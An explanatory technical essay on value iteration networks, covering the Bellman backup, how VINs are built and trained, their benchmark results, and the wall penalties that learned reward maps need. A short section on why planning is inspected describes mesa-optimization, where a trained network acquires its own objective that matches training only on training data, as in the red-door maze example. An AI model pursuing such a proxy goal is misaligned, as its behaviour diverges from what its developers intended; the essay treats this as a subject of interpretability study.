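# Value iteration networks as a reference for planning in freely trained recurrent networks

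## Value iteration on a grid, and why it serves as a comparison

A value iteration network (VIN) is a neural network whose wiring imitates value iteration, a planning algorithm that spreads value outward from a goal across a map. The designers fix the wiring, and training sets the weights. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the design for tasks such as finding a way around obstacles, and other groups have similarly built search trees or forward simulations into networks. A freely trained network is given a task that needs planning but has only general-purpose layers, so whatever procedure it ends up using comes from training. To find out whether training leads such a network to the computation that the designers of a VIN wired in by hand, one first has to know that computation well enough to recognise it.

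### The robot and the backup

A robot moves on a map of square cells, some of them blocked. The cell where the robot stands is the state, and its possible moves (north, south, east, west) are the actions. A reward is a number the robot collects for taking an action in a state, say 1 for driving onto its charging dock and 0 for everything else. The transition probabilities give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to another. For example, "east" might always lead to the eastern neighbour on a dry floor, but leave the robot where it was one time in five on a wet floor because its wheels spin. The discount γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces a reward for every step of delay. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the robot's problem is to find one that collects as much discounted reward as possible.

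The value of a cell is the discounted reward that the robot can expect from there onwards if it acts as well as possible. With the right values in hand, choosing a move is easy, since the robot need only compare the immediate reward and the discounted value that each move leads to. The trouble is that each cell's value depends on its neighbours' values, which depend on their neighbours' values in turn. Value iteration gets around this by starting from a guess, usually zero everywhere, and correcting every cell from the current guesses for the cells one move away:

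$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s')\Big]$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update in this form and uses its usual name, the Bellman backup. One pass over all the cells is a sweep. In the formula, $V_k(s')$ is the current estimate of the value of a cell $s'$ where the robot might land. The sum weights each estimate by $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability of landing in $s'$ after taking action $a$ in cell $s$. The discount γ shrinks the sum because these values lie one step in the future, and $R(s,a)$ adds the move's immediate reward. The total in brackets is the value of one action, called its Q-value, and the maximum selects the largest Q-value.

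Suppose the eastern neighbour has a current value of 0.9, the robot's own cell has a value of 0.81, and the discount is 0.9. On the wet floor, moving east is worth 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81), or about 0.79. If the other three moves are worth less, the cell's new value is 0.79.

Because the update takes the maximum over moves, repeating it finds the best policy without being given one. If it instead averaged over the moves that some fixed policy would make, it would only measure how good that policy is.

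### A corridor, sweep by sweep

In a corridor with the goal at one end, entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the goal's own value stays at zero. Moves always succeed, and the discount factor is 0.9. If all values start at zero, those of the four cells nearest the goal change as follows.

| | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
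| Sweep 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Sweep 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

In the first sweep, only the cell beside the goal has a rewarded move, so its value becomes 1. In the second, the next cell's value becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A cell at distance *d* stays at exactly zero until sweep *d*, when its value becomes 0.9 to the power *d* − 1 and then never changes. The edge of the nonzero region, its wavefront, moves one cell per sweep.

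That pace depends on every cell updating at the same moment, using the previous sweep's values. A program that worked outward from the goal and overwrote values as it went would fill the whole corridor in a single sweep. Networks that process all the cells of a grid in parallel spread values at the pace shown in the table.

Once the values are final, the robot reaches the goal by repeatedly moving to a neighbouring cell with a higher value. Values fall with distance from the goal along the shortest open route, so two cells on either side of a wall can have very different values. The discount determines how quickly the values fall. In Murphy's example of a three-cell corridor, only the step into the goal has any value when the discount is 0. With a discount of 1, every move from every cell is worth 1 because the robot can always reach the goal eventually, so the values no longer favour either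 direction.

### How fast the errors shrink

Value iteration comes with a guarantee. Write $V^*$ for the true optimal values. With a discount of 0.9, after *k* sweeps,

$$\max_s|V_k(s)-V^*(s)|\;\le\;0.9^k\,\max_s|V_0(s)-V^*(s)|$$

After *k* iterations, the largest error on the map is at most 0.9ᵏ times the largest error at the start. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this bound to Denardo in 1967, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) states the same bound for Q-values.

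If two value maps differ by at most *e* in every cell, they differ by at most 0.9*e* after one backup is applied to both. The rewards are the same in both and cancel. The averages over next cells differ by at most *e*, because the probabilities sum to one, and the discount reduces this to 0.9*e*. Taking the best action cannot increase the difference. Since a backup leaves $V^*$ unchanged, using $V^*$ as one of the two maps shows that each sweep multiplies the worst error by 0.9 or less.

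In a long corridor the bound is exact. The largest error at the start is 1, at the cell beside the goal. After *k* sweeps the largest error is at distance *k* + 1 from the goal, where the value is still zero but should be 0.9 to the power *k*. In a corridor of four cells the bound is loose, since after four sweeps it allows an error of 0.656 but the actual error is zero.

Convergence slows as the discount approaches 1. Cutting the bound to a hundredth of the initial error takes 44 sweeps at a discount of 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. Chi and colleagues express this through the "effective horizon", 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

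The guarantee covers only the exact backup. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that approximating the values or the maximum can change how the procedure converges. The argument above also requires probabilities that sum to one and a discount below one, and a neural network's trained weights need not satisfy either condition.

### Convolution, recurrence and gates

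Convolution, the operation behind most image-recognition networks of the 2010s, links value iteration to neural networks. A convolution slides a small table of weights, called a kernel, across a grid of numbers. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the kernel by the weights and adds up the products, and these sums form a new grid. The weights are shared, meaning they are the same at every position. A 3×3 kernel applied to one grid therefore has nine weights whether the map is ten cells wide or a thousand, and a rule learned in one part of the map applies everywhere on it. A layer usually has several kernels, and each produces its own output grid, or channel.

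Value iteration on a grid is a convolution followed by a maximum, repeated, and Tamar and colleagues built their network on this observation. For the move "east" on a dry floor, the convolution kernel has 0.9 on the eastern neighbour and zeros elsewhere. Applied to the map of current values, it gives every cell the discounted value of the cell to its east. On the wet floor, the weights are 0.72 on the eastern neighbour and 0.18 in the centre. A second small kernel, applied to a map of rewards, can add the reward for the move. Each move gets its own channel of Q-values this way, and taking the largest value across the channels at each cell completes one sweep of Bellman backups.

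Shared weights suit a world where moves work the same way everywhere, but a wall blocks moves that would succeed elsewhere. The simplest remedy, which Tamar and colleagues describe, is to keep the movement rule unchanged and put a negative reward near obstacles, so that the best plan avoids them.

Value iteration repeats the same sweep, and a recurrent network can do this by feeding a layer's output back into the same layer, with the same weights. Looping the convolution and the maximum ten times performs ten sweeps.

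Most recurrent networks have no built-in planning procedure like value iteration. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a common general-purpose design, carries a store of numbers from step to step and controls it with gates, which are multipliers that the network recomputes at each step. The new memory is usually *f* × old memory + *i* × *j*, where *j* is the candidate new content, *i* sets how much of it to write, and *f*, the forget gate, sets how much of the old content to keep. Another gate, *o*, controls how much of the memory the rest of the network can read. A convolutional LSTM, or ConvLSTM, keeps such a memory at every cell of a grid. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which 3×3 convolutions compute all four quantities, so each cell's memory depends on what its neighbours held a moment earlier.

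Nothing in a ConvLSTM is labelled reward or discount, and there is no maximum over actions. Training might arrange the gates to approximate a Bellman backup, or to do something else that solves the same mazes. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, left this choice to training. They stacked ConvLSTMs, ran the stack several times per move, and trained the result on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, among other tasks. More recently, *Looped Actor* (2026) takes the same approach. It distinguishes networks with built-in algorithmic templates from those that repeat a shared general module, and uses a looped transformer of the second kind to choose actions.

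### Why look inside at all

AI safety gives one reason to care how a network reaches the goal, as well as whether it does. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches for good weights. Mesa-optimization happens when training produces a network that is itself an optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*). The network then has its own objective, which its programmers did not write. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that this objective needs to agree with the training objective only on the training data, and that the problem is not limited to agents and could also arise in a network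 that predicts the next word.

In the standard toy case, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in training mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward. The worry is that the agent's skill will carry over to new mazes but the goal will not. If the new mazes have blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate flawlessly to a red object. A network that had only memorised good moves would more likely get lost.

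Not every learned search should be treated as a hazard. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the link they draw between search and coherent objectives is an assumption, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for such objectives. But they define an optimizer by its internal structure, so behaviour alone does not show whether a system is one. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably without doing any search.

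For much the same reason, good performance is poor evidence that a network computes values. In the corridor, a network that always steps right performs perfectly as long as the goal is on the right, without computing any values. Such shortcuts are harder to learn in richer tasks, but they are still possible. Tamar and colleagues concede that with enough data a purely reactive network could in principle map every task to its best policy. On navigation maps of 32×32 cells, Guez and colleagues found that after ten million steps of training their recurrent agent solved 99% of the maps, a VIN 97% and a plain convolutional network 90%. Those scores don't show which of the three networks, if any, computed a value for each cell.

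Guez and colleagues proposed sharper behavioural tests: whether an agent generalises to new layouts, learns from little data, and improves when given extra time to compute before its first move. The last test is the most informative, because a fixed lookup table would not improve with extra time. But any procedure that improves its answer in stages would pass it, not just value iteration. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) similarly objected that behaviour that looks like planning may come from other mechanisms, and then examined the Sokoban agent's activations.

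Examining a network's internals helps only if one knows what to look for, and two studies of the same network describe it differently. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguished having a plan, a sequence of future actions, from searching, which means generating several plans and selecting the one with the best predicted outcome. They concluded, with low confidence, that their network had plans but did not search. In the 2025 study of path channels, an overlapping team analysed the network in more detail and presented it as a mesa-optimizer. New evidence explains some of that shift, and some probably comes from the lack of an agreed account of what search looks like in weights and activations.

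A designed planner can serve as a comparison for a trained network. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) gave the general argument for using networks of known structure, which is that we can't tell whether an interpretation of a network is right unless we know what program the network has learned. They therefore compiled programs directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind language models. *InterpBench* (2024) objects that these compiled networks look very different from trained ones, with most of their weights and activations at zero. A VIN lies between compiled and trained networks. Its architecture has designated places for rewards, values and transitions, so a researcher knows where to look for each, but its weights are learned by gradient descent, as in other trained networks.

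Value iteration is only one way to plan. A network that searched forward from the robot, trying out sequences of moves, would also be an optimizer but need not show values spreading from the goal. A failure to match a VIN would therefore be evidence against value iteration, but not against search in general. The architecture also doesn't force a VIN to perform value iteration. Tamar and colleagues say only that it can perform an approximate version, and training may produce weights that compute something else, so the VIN itself needs checking before anyone compares another network with it.

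## How a value iteration network is built

The main test in the 2016 paper was to guide a robot to a goal on a square map with randomly placed obstacles. The robot can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, and the network has to output the robot's next move. Tracing an 8×8 map through the network shows where each component of value iteration is implemented and which components training can change.

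### From a map to a move

The network receives the map as two 8×8 grids. One has a 1 at every obstacle, the other has a 1 at the goal, and all other entries are 0. The network receives the robot's coordinates separately and uses them only at the end.

Two convolution layers turn these grids into the reward map, which has one number per cell. Tamar and colleagues gave the first layer 150 kernels of 3×3 weights and the second a single kernel that merges the 150 results. This may be more than the network needs to tell a goal from an obstacle. onlytailei's *Value Iteration Networks in PyTorch*, a public reimplementation based on the original code, has no nonlinearity between the two layers, so together they can do no more than a single 3×3 kernel over the two input grids, plus a constant.

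Next comes the planning loop. It has ten channels, and each channel *a* has two 3×3 kernels of its own: a reward kernel $W^R_a$, which slides over the reward map, and a transition kernel $W^V_a$, which slides over the current value map. Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018), in *Gated Path Planning Networks*, write the update with the two kernels separated. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$Q^{(k)}_a(x,y)=\sum_{i,j=-1}^{1}\Big[W^R_a(i,j)\,R(x+i,y+j)+W^V_a(i,j)\,V^{(k-1)}(x+i,y+j)\Big]$$

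$$V^{(k)}(x,y)=\max_a Q^{(k)}_a(x,y)$$

Here $(x,y)$ is a cell, and the offsets *i* and *j* run over the cell and its eight neighbours. The reward map $R$ stays fixed, and the value map $V$ starts at zero and changes at each iteration. Each weight in $W^V_a$ replaces the product of the discount and a transition probability, so the discount does not appear separately. If a trained kernel represented discounted probabilities, its nine weights would add up to the discount.

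A VIN takes the maximum over the ten channels at each cell, so the value map stays the same size as the original map. Image-recognition networks usually take the maximum over neighbouring pixels instead, which shrinks the image.

On 8×8 maps, the network repeats this update ten times. In onlytailei's code, setting K to 10 produces ten value maps, and one extra convolution then computes the final Q-values. The network then uses the robot's coordinates for the first time, keeping only the ten Q-values at the robot's cell. A last layer of weights combines these ten numbers into eight scores, one per move, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

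The loop does not use the robot's position, so one value map works for every starting cell on a given map. During training, Tamar and colleagues therefore computed the value map once for each map and reused it for all the examples from that map.

For each example, an exact planner supplies the correct move, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make that move more probable. The training data include no target rewards or values for any cell. The gradient passes back from the move probabilities, through all ten iterations, to the layers that produce the reward map. At each maximum, it passes only through the channel with the largest Q-value.

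### Weights that make the backup exact

On an open grid, a person can choose weights that turn the loop into exact value iteration. Suppose there are four moves and the discount is 0.9. With north at the top, the kernels for "east" are

$$W^V_{\text{east}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0.9\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad W^R_{\text{east}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The transition kernel is the one for "east" on the dry floor, and the reward kernel adds the reward for entering the eastern neighbour. The kernels for the other three moves are rotated copies of these. The reward map is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The convolution pads the map with zeros, so a move off the map has a value of 0.

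On a 3×3 grid with the goal in the top right corner, the value map then develops as follows, with each row read from west to east.

| | After update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0, 1, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0.9 | 0.9, 1.81, 0.9 |
| Middle row | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.9, 1 | 0.81, 0.9, 1.81 |
| Bottom row | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.9 | 0, 0.81, 0.9 |

At update 2, the centre cell's northern and eastern neighbours both have a value of 1 from update 1, so its "north" and "east" channels each hold 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The "south" and "west" channels hold 0, so the maximum is 0.9. For a robot in that cell, the output layer only has to favour the moves with the larger Q-values. The bottom left cell is four moves from the goal, so its value is still zero after three updates.

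The last column contains a 1.81 because the kernels above treat the goal like any other cell. In the corridor of the previous section, the run ended at the goal, so a cell beside it kept a value of 1. Here, a robot standing on the goal could step off, step back on and earn the reward again, so the goal's own value rises to 0.9 at update 2 and raises its neighbours' values at update 3. The backup is exact for a world in which the robot can collect the reward repeatedly. If the loop kept running, the cells beside the goal would settle at about 5.26. The values of the cells farther away would grow by the same factor, so the best moves towards the goal would stay the same.

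*Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2018) stresses that a planner for tasks with an end must represent the end somehow. Its design rewards the robot for entering a cell and penalises it for leaving one. A VIN can do the same with −1 at the centre of all four reward kernels, so that leaving the goal gives a reward of −1, and a fifth channel for staying put, with 0.9 at the centre of its transition kernel and a reward kernel of zeros. Stepping off the goal is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 and staying there is worth 0, so the maximum keeps the goal's value at 0. The other cells get the same values, at the same updates, as corridor cells at the same distance from the goal.

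On a map with obstacles, the reward map would also need penalties near them.

Others have chosen such weights by hand. Wunsch and Marks (2000), in *The Cellular Simultaneous Recurrent Network Adaptive Critic Design*, derived a closed-form solution for an older kind of maze network, so it didn't need training. *Generation of Paths in a Maze using a Deep Network without Learning* (2020) goes further, using only max-pooling layers on mazes with more than half a billion nodes. Spreading information over a known map therefore requires no learning. Learning becomes useful when nobody has specified what the parts of the map mean or what the moves do.

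### What the designers fix and what training sets

In a VIN, each kernel covers a 3×3 patch, the same kernels apply at every cell and in every iteration, and each iteration ends with a maximum over channels. The designers choose these features, along with the number of channels, the number of iterations and the rule for selecting the Q-values at the robot's cell. The network carries forward one number per cell from each iteration to the next. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the VIN as a recurrent convolutional network with an essentially one-dimensional memory at each position and an unconventional nonlinearity, the maximum.

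A VIN keeps only one number per cell between iterations, so it cannot record, for instance, that the route through a certain cell leads west. Directions exist only in the Q-values, which the network recomputes from the value map at each iteration. Everything the loop has computed about a distant goal must fit into that one grid of values.

Training sets everything else. In onlytailei's version, that is 3,260 parameters: 3,000 in the layers that make the reward map, 180 in the kernels of the planning loop and 80 in the output layer. None of these counts depends on the size of the map, so the same parameters could in principle be used on a larger map with more iterations. In experiments by Nardelli and colleagues, however, VINs were hard to train with reinforcement learning, and the trained networks did not readily carry over to larger maps.

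The 180 kernel weights can take any values, including negative ones, so the convergence guarantee for value iteration may not hold. The channels also need not correspond to moves, since there are ten channels for eight moves and the output layer can mix them in any proportion. Only an inspection of the trained kernels could justify calling a channel "east".

Even a VIN that did perform value iteration could produce values on a different scale than expected. If training doubled every number in the reward map, all the values and Q-values would double too, because both convolutions and the maximum preserve the factor. Halving the output weights would then restore the original move probabilities. Comparisons of a trained value map with the true values should therefore use the order of the cells and the ratios between their values, since the absolute numbers mean little.

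### Earlier maze networks

The idea of spreading distances through a grid of identical cells predates the VIN. Pang and Werbos (1998), in *Neural Network Design for J Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, gave every square of a maze a network of five neurons, with the same weights in every square. At each iteration, a square's network received the square's obstacle and goal markings, one signal from each of its four neighbours, and its own five outputs from the previous iteration. After 20 iterations, one output per square was supposed to equal the length of the shortest path to the goal. A robot could then move at each step to the neighbouring square with the smallest value.

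Like a VIN, this network carries information across the map by applying shared local weights repeatedly, but it has no built-in operation for comparing moves. The true distances satisfy a Bellman equation that includes a minimum, and the five neurons had to learn some substitute for that minimum.

Pang and Werbos trained their network on a single 5×5 maze with three obstacles. The distances it learned had small errors, but following them always gave an optimal move. A comparable network without recurrence failed to learn the maze, as did a recurrent network whose training accounted only for the final iteration and treated the results of earlier iterations as fixed. They left new mazes for later work.

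Ilin, Kozma and Werbos (2007), in *Beyond Feedforward Models Trained by Backpropagation*, took up that question by training on 30 mazes and testing on ten unseen ones of the same small size. They replaced the usual gradient descent with an extended Kalman filter, a method from control engineering that keeps a running estimate of how uncertain each weight is and how the weights vary together. After 150 training cycles, 75 to 80% of the directions on the unseen mazes were correct. With gradient-based training, the figure stayed near 50%, which they treat as chance level, even after 500 cycles. They knew that hand-designed weights could solve the problem, so the difficulty was in training.

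These early networks got much more help from their training data than a VIN does. An exact algorithm had computed the true distance for every square, and training pushed each output towards that distance. If such a network ends up with a map of distances, that is because it was trained to produce one. Tamar and colleagues instead built the comparison between moves into the network and gave it only correct moves to learn from. A sensible value map in a VIN is therefore partly due to the architecture, but the network was never given the values.

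### The 2016 results

For the grid experiments, Tamar and colleagues generated 5,000 random maps of each size and computed seven shortest paths on each, between random starting cells and goals. Every step of every path became a training example. They compared the VIN with two reactive networks, which have no planning stage. One was an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) with five convolution layers. The other was a fully convolutional network (FCN) with three layers, modelled on systems that label every pixel of an image.

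Each network had to steer the robot to the goal on unseen maps without hitting an obstacle. The table gives the share of routes that succeeded and, in brackets, the share of moves that differed from the exact planner's.

| Map | VIN | CNN | FCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% (0.4%) | 97.9% (2%) | 97.3% (1%) |
| 16×16 | 99.3% (5%) | 87.6% (10%) | 88.3% (7%) |
| 28×28 | 97% (11%) | 74.2% (13%) | 76.6% (9%) |

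The networks had similar failure rates on the small maps, but on the largest, the CNN failed on about one route in four and the VIN on about one in thirty.

Judging the networks by prediction loss, shown in brackets, would have given a very different impression. On 28×28 maps the FCN agreed with the planner more often than the VIN did, yet it failed nearly eight times as often. If every disagreement with the planner ruined a route, a network that disagreed on 11% of moves, as the VIN did, would complete only about one 20-move route in ten. The VIN completed 97% of its routes, so nearly all of its disagreements must have been harmless.

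Ties are a likely reason for the gap. From the centre of the 3×3 grid above, north and east are equally good, but a training path contains only one of them, and a network that picks the other is counted as wrong. The prediction loss gives that choice the same weight as driving into a wall. Tamar and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They say the VIN's structure confines its errors to less important parts of the route, whereas the reactive networks learn the easily predictable moves but still fail on the whole route. Agreement with an expert's moves is therefore a poor guide to whether a network plans.

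Comparing route lengths is not much better. On 16×16 maps, the CNN's successful routes were on average slightly closer to the shortest length than the VIN's. But this average excludes failed routes, and the CNN failed on far more maps, presumably the harder ones.

Random obstacles also leave plenty of open space, so a network can often do well by heading roughly towards the goal. Later studies used generated mazes instead. Lee and colleagues made theirs with a depth-first search and then removed some of the walls. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers* (2024) tests the original VIN on mazes of 35×35 cells.

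#### Depth and shared weights

On the largest maps, the VIN applies 36 updates in a row while the CNN has only five layers, so perhaps any network as deep as the VIN would have done as well, even without computing values. The FCN's first layer has kernels large enough to span the whole map, so information about the goal can reach every cell in a single step. It still scored only 76.6%, which counts against the idea that depth helps only by letting that information travel further. On 28×28 maps, however, that first layer needs about 900,000 weights, and 5,000 maps may not be enough to train them.

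Tamar and colleagues tested the effect of depth more directly by untying the weights. An untied VIN has separate kernels for each iteration, so it is as deep as the standard VIN but has about twenty times as many kernel weights on 16×16 maps. When trained on a fifth of the data, the standard VIN succeeded on 98.2% of routes and the untied one on 91.9%. The figures were 99.4% and 95.2% with half of the data, and 99.3% and 95.6% with all of it.

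Tamar and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra weights, which need more data. The gap shrinks as the data grow, but it remained with the largest training set. Both versions had a prediction loss of 5% there, so the loss again did not reflect a real difference in success.

Applying the same rule repeatedly therefore helps, and depth alone does not explain the VIN's results. The test does not show whether the rest of the design matters, because the untied network also has 3×3 kernels, one value per cell and a maximum over channels. A network that repeated a quite different local rule might benefit just as much from shared weights.

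#### Learning without an expert

All of these networks learned from the moves of an exact planner, but Nardelli and colleagues argue that a method for learning to plan should not require an existing planner. In a further experiment, Tamar and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out moves and learns from the rewards. The robot had four possible moves, and it earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 for falling into a hole and lost 0.01 for any other step.

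An untrained robot almost never reaches a distant goal by chance, so training began with the goal one step away. Whenever the average return passed a threshold, the distance grew by one step.

On unseen 8×8 maps, the VIN reached the goal in 90.9% of runs and a CNN in 86.9%. On 16×16 maps, the VIN succeeded in 82.5% of runs and the CNN in 33.1%, even though the CNN had twice as many training iterations. Both networks learned by trial and error, so the VIN's advantage on larger maps does not come from imitating a planner. Both did worse than the networks trained on expert examples, but the two sets of experiments also used different moves and different networks, so it is hard to judge how much learning by trial and error reduced performance.

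#### Beyond simple grids

Two experiments used the value map as a rough guide for tasks not set on a grid. In one, the network had to push a particle with mass and inertia around obstacles, and the VIN planned on a coarse 16×16 version of the scene. On unseen scenes, the particle ended at an average distance of 0.35 from the target, against 0.59 with a CNN. With only 200 training scenes, Tamar and colleagues started this VIN from hand-set transition kernels. For a move to the north-west, for example, the kernel held the discount in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether training can find such kernels unaided.

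In the other experiment, the network had to follow links through a children's encyclopedia website to reach a page that matched a query. The VIN planned on a small graph of the site's main categories. Starting from the home page, the VIN succeeded in 1,030 of 2,000 attempts, about the same as a reactive network, which succeeded in 1,025. Starting from random pages, the VIN succeeded in 346 of 4,000 attempts and the reactive network in 304. Tamar and colleagues suggest that a reactive network may fail to go back up to the home page before entering another branch. This explanation is plausible, but the gain is only about one percentage point.

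The reward map was hardest to produce in the experiment with photographs of Mars. Each input was a 128×128-pixel overhead greyscale image, which Tamar and colleagues divided into a 16×16 grid. A cell counted as an obstacle if its terrain contained a slope of 10 degrees or more. The slopes came from elevation data that the network never received, so it had to detect steep ground from light and shade alone. The only change to the design was two more convolution layers in front of the reward map.

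After training on 10,000 images, the VIN succeeded on 84.8% of routes in unseen images. For comparison, Tamar and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise obstacles in the same images, using labels from the elevation data, and passed its obstacle maps to an exact planner. This combination succeeded on 90.3% of routes, and because the planner was exact, the remaining failures came from misjudged terrain. The VIN came within six percentage points of this result although it was trained on moves, without obstacle labels. Its image layers had to learn which ground to avoid from errors in the predicted moves, passed back through the planning loop.

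## What training puts into the reward map and transition kernel

The reward map and transition kernels of a trained VIN don't have to describe the maze the robot moves in. The kernels are the same at every cell, so a kernel that carries value across open floor also carries it through a wall.

Tamar and colleagues assumed only that some planning problem exists whose solution helps with the real task, and they used training to find one. The planning problem inside the network does not have to match the real one. Their general design lets the transitions depend on the map, but in the grid experiments they used the same kernels for every map.

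"Value Iteration Networks" plots the learned rewards for a sample map. Obstacles have very negative rewards, the goal has a very positive one, and open ground has a small, constant negative reward. The value map peaks at the goal and slopes up towards it around the obstacles. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in a VIN trained on mazes, with a large negative reward on every wall and a large positive one at the goal. These VINs therefore plan on an open grid where entering a wall carries a large penalty. Each plot shows only one map, so we can't tell how reliably the penalties are large enough to keep plans out of the walls.

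### How large the wall penalty must be

The required size follows from the Bellman backup. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and moves always succeed. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, entering a wall gives a reward of −*p*, and all other moves give a reward of 0.

If a wall one cell thick separates the robot from the goal, crossing it takes two moves and is worth −*p* + 0.9. An open detour of *d* moves is worth 0.9 to the power *d* − 1. Crossing looks better whenever

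$$p<0.9-0.9^{\,d-1}$$

A penalty *p* of 0.18 is enough to keep the robot out of the wall when the detour takes 4 moves. A 10-move detour requires about 0.52, and a 20-move detour about 0.77. A robot that enters a wall can collect at most 1, one step later, so entering is worth at most 0.9 − *p*. A penalty of 0.9 is therefore enough for any detour, because an open route to the goal is always worth more than zero. Under these assumptions, a penalty larger than the reward at the goal is always safe.

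With such a penalty, every open cell with an open route to the goal gets exactly its true value. Lee and colleagues write that VINs cannot solve a maze in the same way as value iteration on the true model. They are right about the transitions, but the two methods can still give open cells the same values.

In this example, a wall cell beside the goal has a value of 1, just like an open cell beside the goal, because the robot is penalised for entering the wall, not for being inside it. If the reward kernels instead had their weight at the centre, the penalty would apply to the wall cell itself, and the cell would have a low value. A plan can therefore avoid walls even when the values inside them are high.

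The small negative reward on open ground changes the condition. Suppose each ordinary step gives a reward of −0.1, the wall penalty is 1.5, and the robot is in a sealed room with the goal just behind the wall. Walking around the room forever is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1. Crossing the wall appears to be worth more, −1.5 + 0.9 = −0.6, even though the penalty exceeds the reward at the goal. In the true maze the robot cannot leave the room, so no move is worth more than −1.

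The same penalty also fails when a way out exists but is long. With these rewards, a detour of *d* moves is worth 2 × 0.9^(*d* − 1) − 1, which falls below −0.6 at 17 moves. To rule out both errors, the penalty must be at least 0.9 plus the total lost by walking forever, or 1.9 here. Lee and colleagues' mazes are all fully connected, so their training examples could correct the error on long detours but not the one in a sealed room.

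A penalty differs more from a real wall when moves are unreliable. For example, a robot driving along a corridor may slide towards each side wall one time in ten. In the true maze, the wall stops the robot and it loses a little time. In a VIN with a wall penalty of 2, the slides reduce the reward by 0.4 per step on average, so the network would undervalue narrow corridors.

### A goal that keeps paying

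The derivation so far assumed that the run ends at the goal, which a VIN's kernels do not ensure by themselves. Suppose the reward kernels pay 1 for each step that begins on the goal, and there is no channel for staying put. If $V_g$ is the goal's final value and $V_n$ is the value of a cell beside it, then

$$V_g=1+0.9\,V_n,\qquad V_n=0.9\,V_g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_g=\frac{1}{1-0.81}\approx 5.26$$

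If the run ended at the goal, $V_g$ would be 1. A cell $d$ moves from the goal has $0.9^d$ times the goal's value whether or not the run ends there, so the order of the cells and the ratios between their values are unchanged. If the reward is instead given on entering the goal, as in the previous section, the cells beside the goal have a value of 5.26 and the goal itself has only 4.74. The value map that Tamar and colleagues plotted peaks at the goal, which fits a reward for being at the goal better than a reward for entering it.

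The cells' values also keep their order if the network stops after a limited number of updates, but the ratios between them change. A more distant cell has had fewer updates in which repeat rewards could add to its value, so values can drop more sharply from one cell to the next than they would from the discount alone.

Receiving the goal reward repeatedly also raises the wall penalty that the network needs. When steps carry no penalty, a wall cell beside the goal has a value of 4.74 − *p*, so the wall penalty *p* must be at least 4.74 to keep the cell from attracting the robot. A wall penalty of 0.9 was enough when the run ended at the goal.

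The previous section's remedy, subtracting reward when the robot leaves the goal, means that walls need a larger penalty. The network has one reward map, so the kernel weight that subtracts reward when the robot leaves a rewarding cell also gives back the penalty when it leaves a wall. Crossing a thin wall to the goal is then worth −*p* + 0.9 × (1 + *p*), or 0.9 − 0.1*p*, and the penalty must reach 9 to bring this value down to zero. With or without the remedy, the walls have to be very negative compared with the reward at the goal, as they appear to be in the published plots.

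### Trained VINs near walls

Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and checked, for each cell, whether every legal move scored higher than every move into a wall. In 24.6% of cells, at least one move into a wall scored as high as or higher than a legal move. If steps carry no penalty and the collision penalty is above the threshold, legal moves are never worth less than zero and collisions always are, so exact backups would rank the moves correctly in every cell. Either the learned penalties were too small or some other part of the network distorted the scores.

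Ishida and Henriques read too much into the 24.6% when they treat it as an unacceptable chance of collision. The robot takes only the highest-scoring move, but a cell fails the test if any legal move scores below a collision. Training also does little to make the network rank bad moves correctly, because the examples contain only good ones.

They also observed that the robot often got stuck at a local maximum, a place other than the goal where the value map is higher than in its surroundings. This is stronger evidence against exact value iteration, because converged exact values have no such maxima in open cells with a route to the goal.

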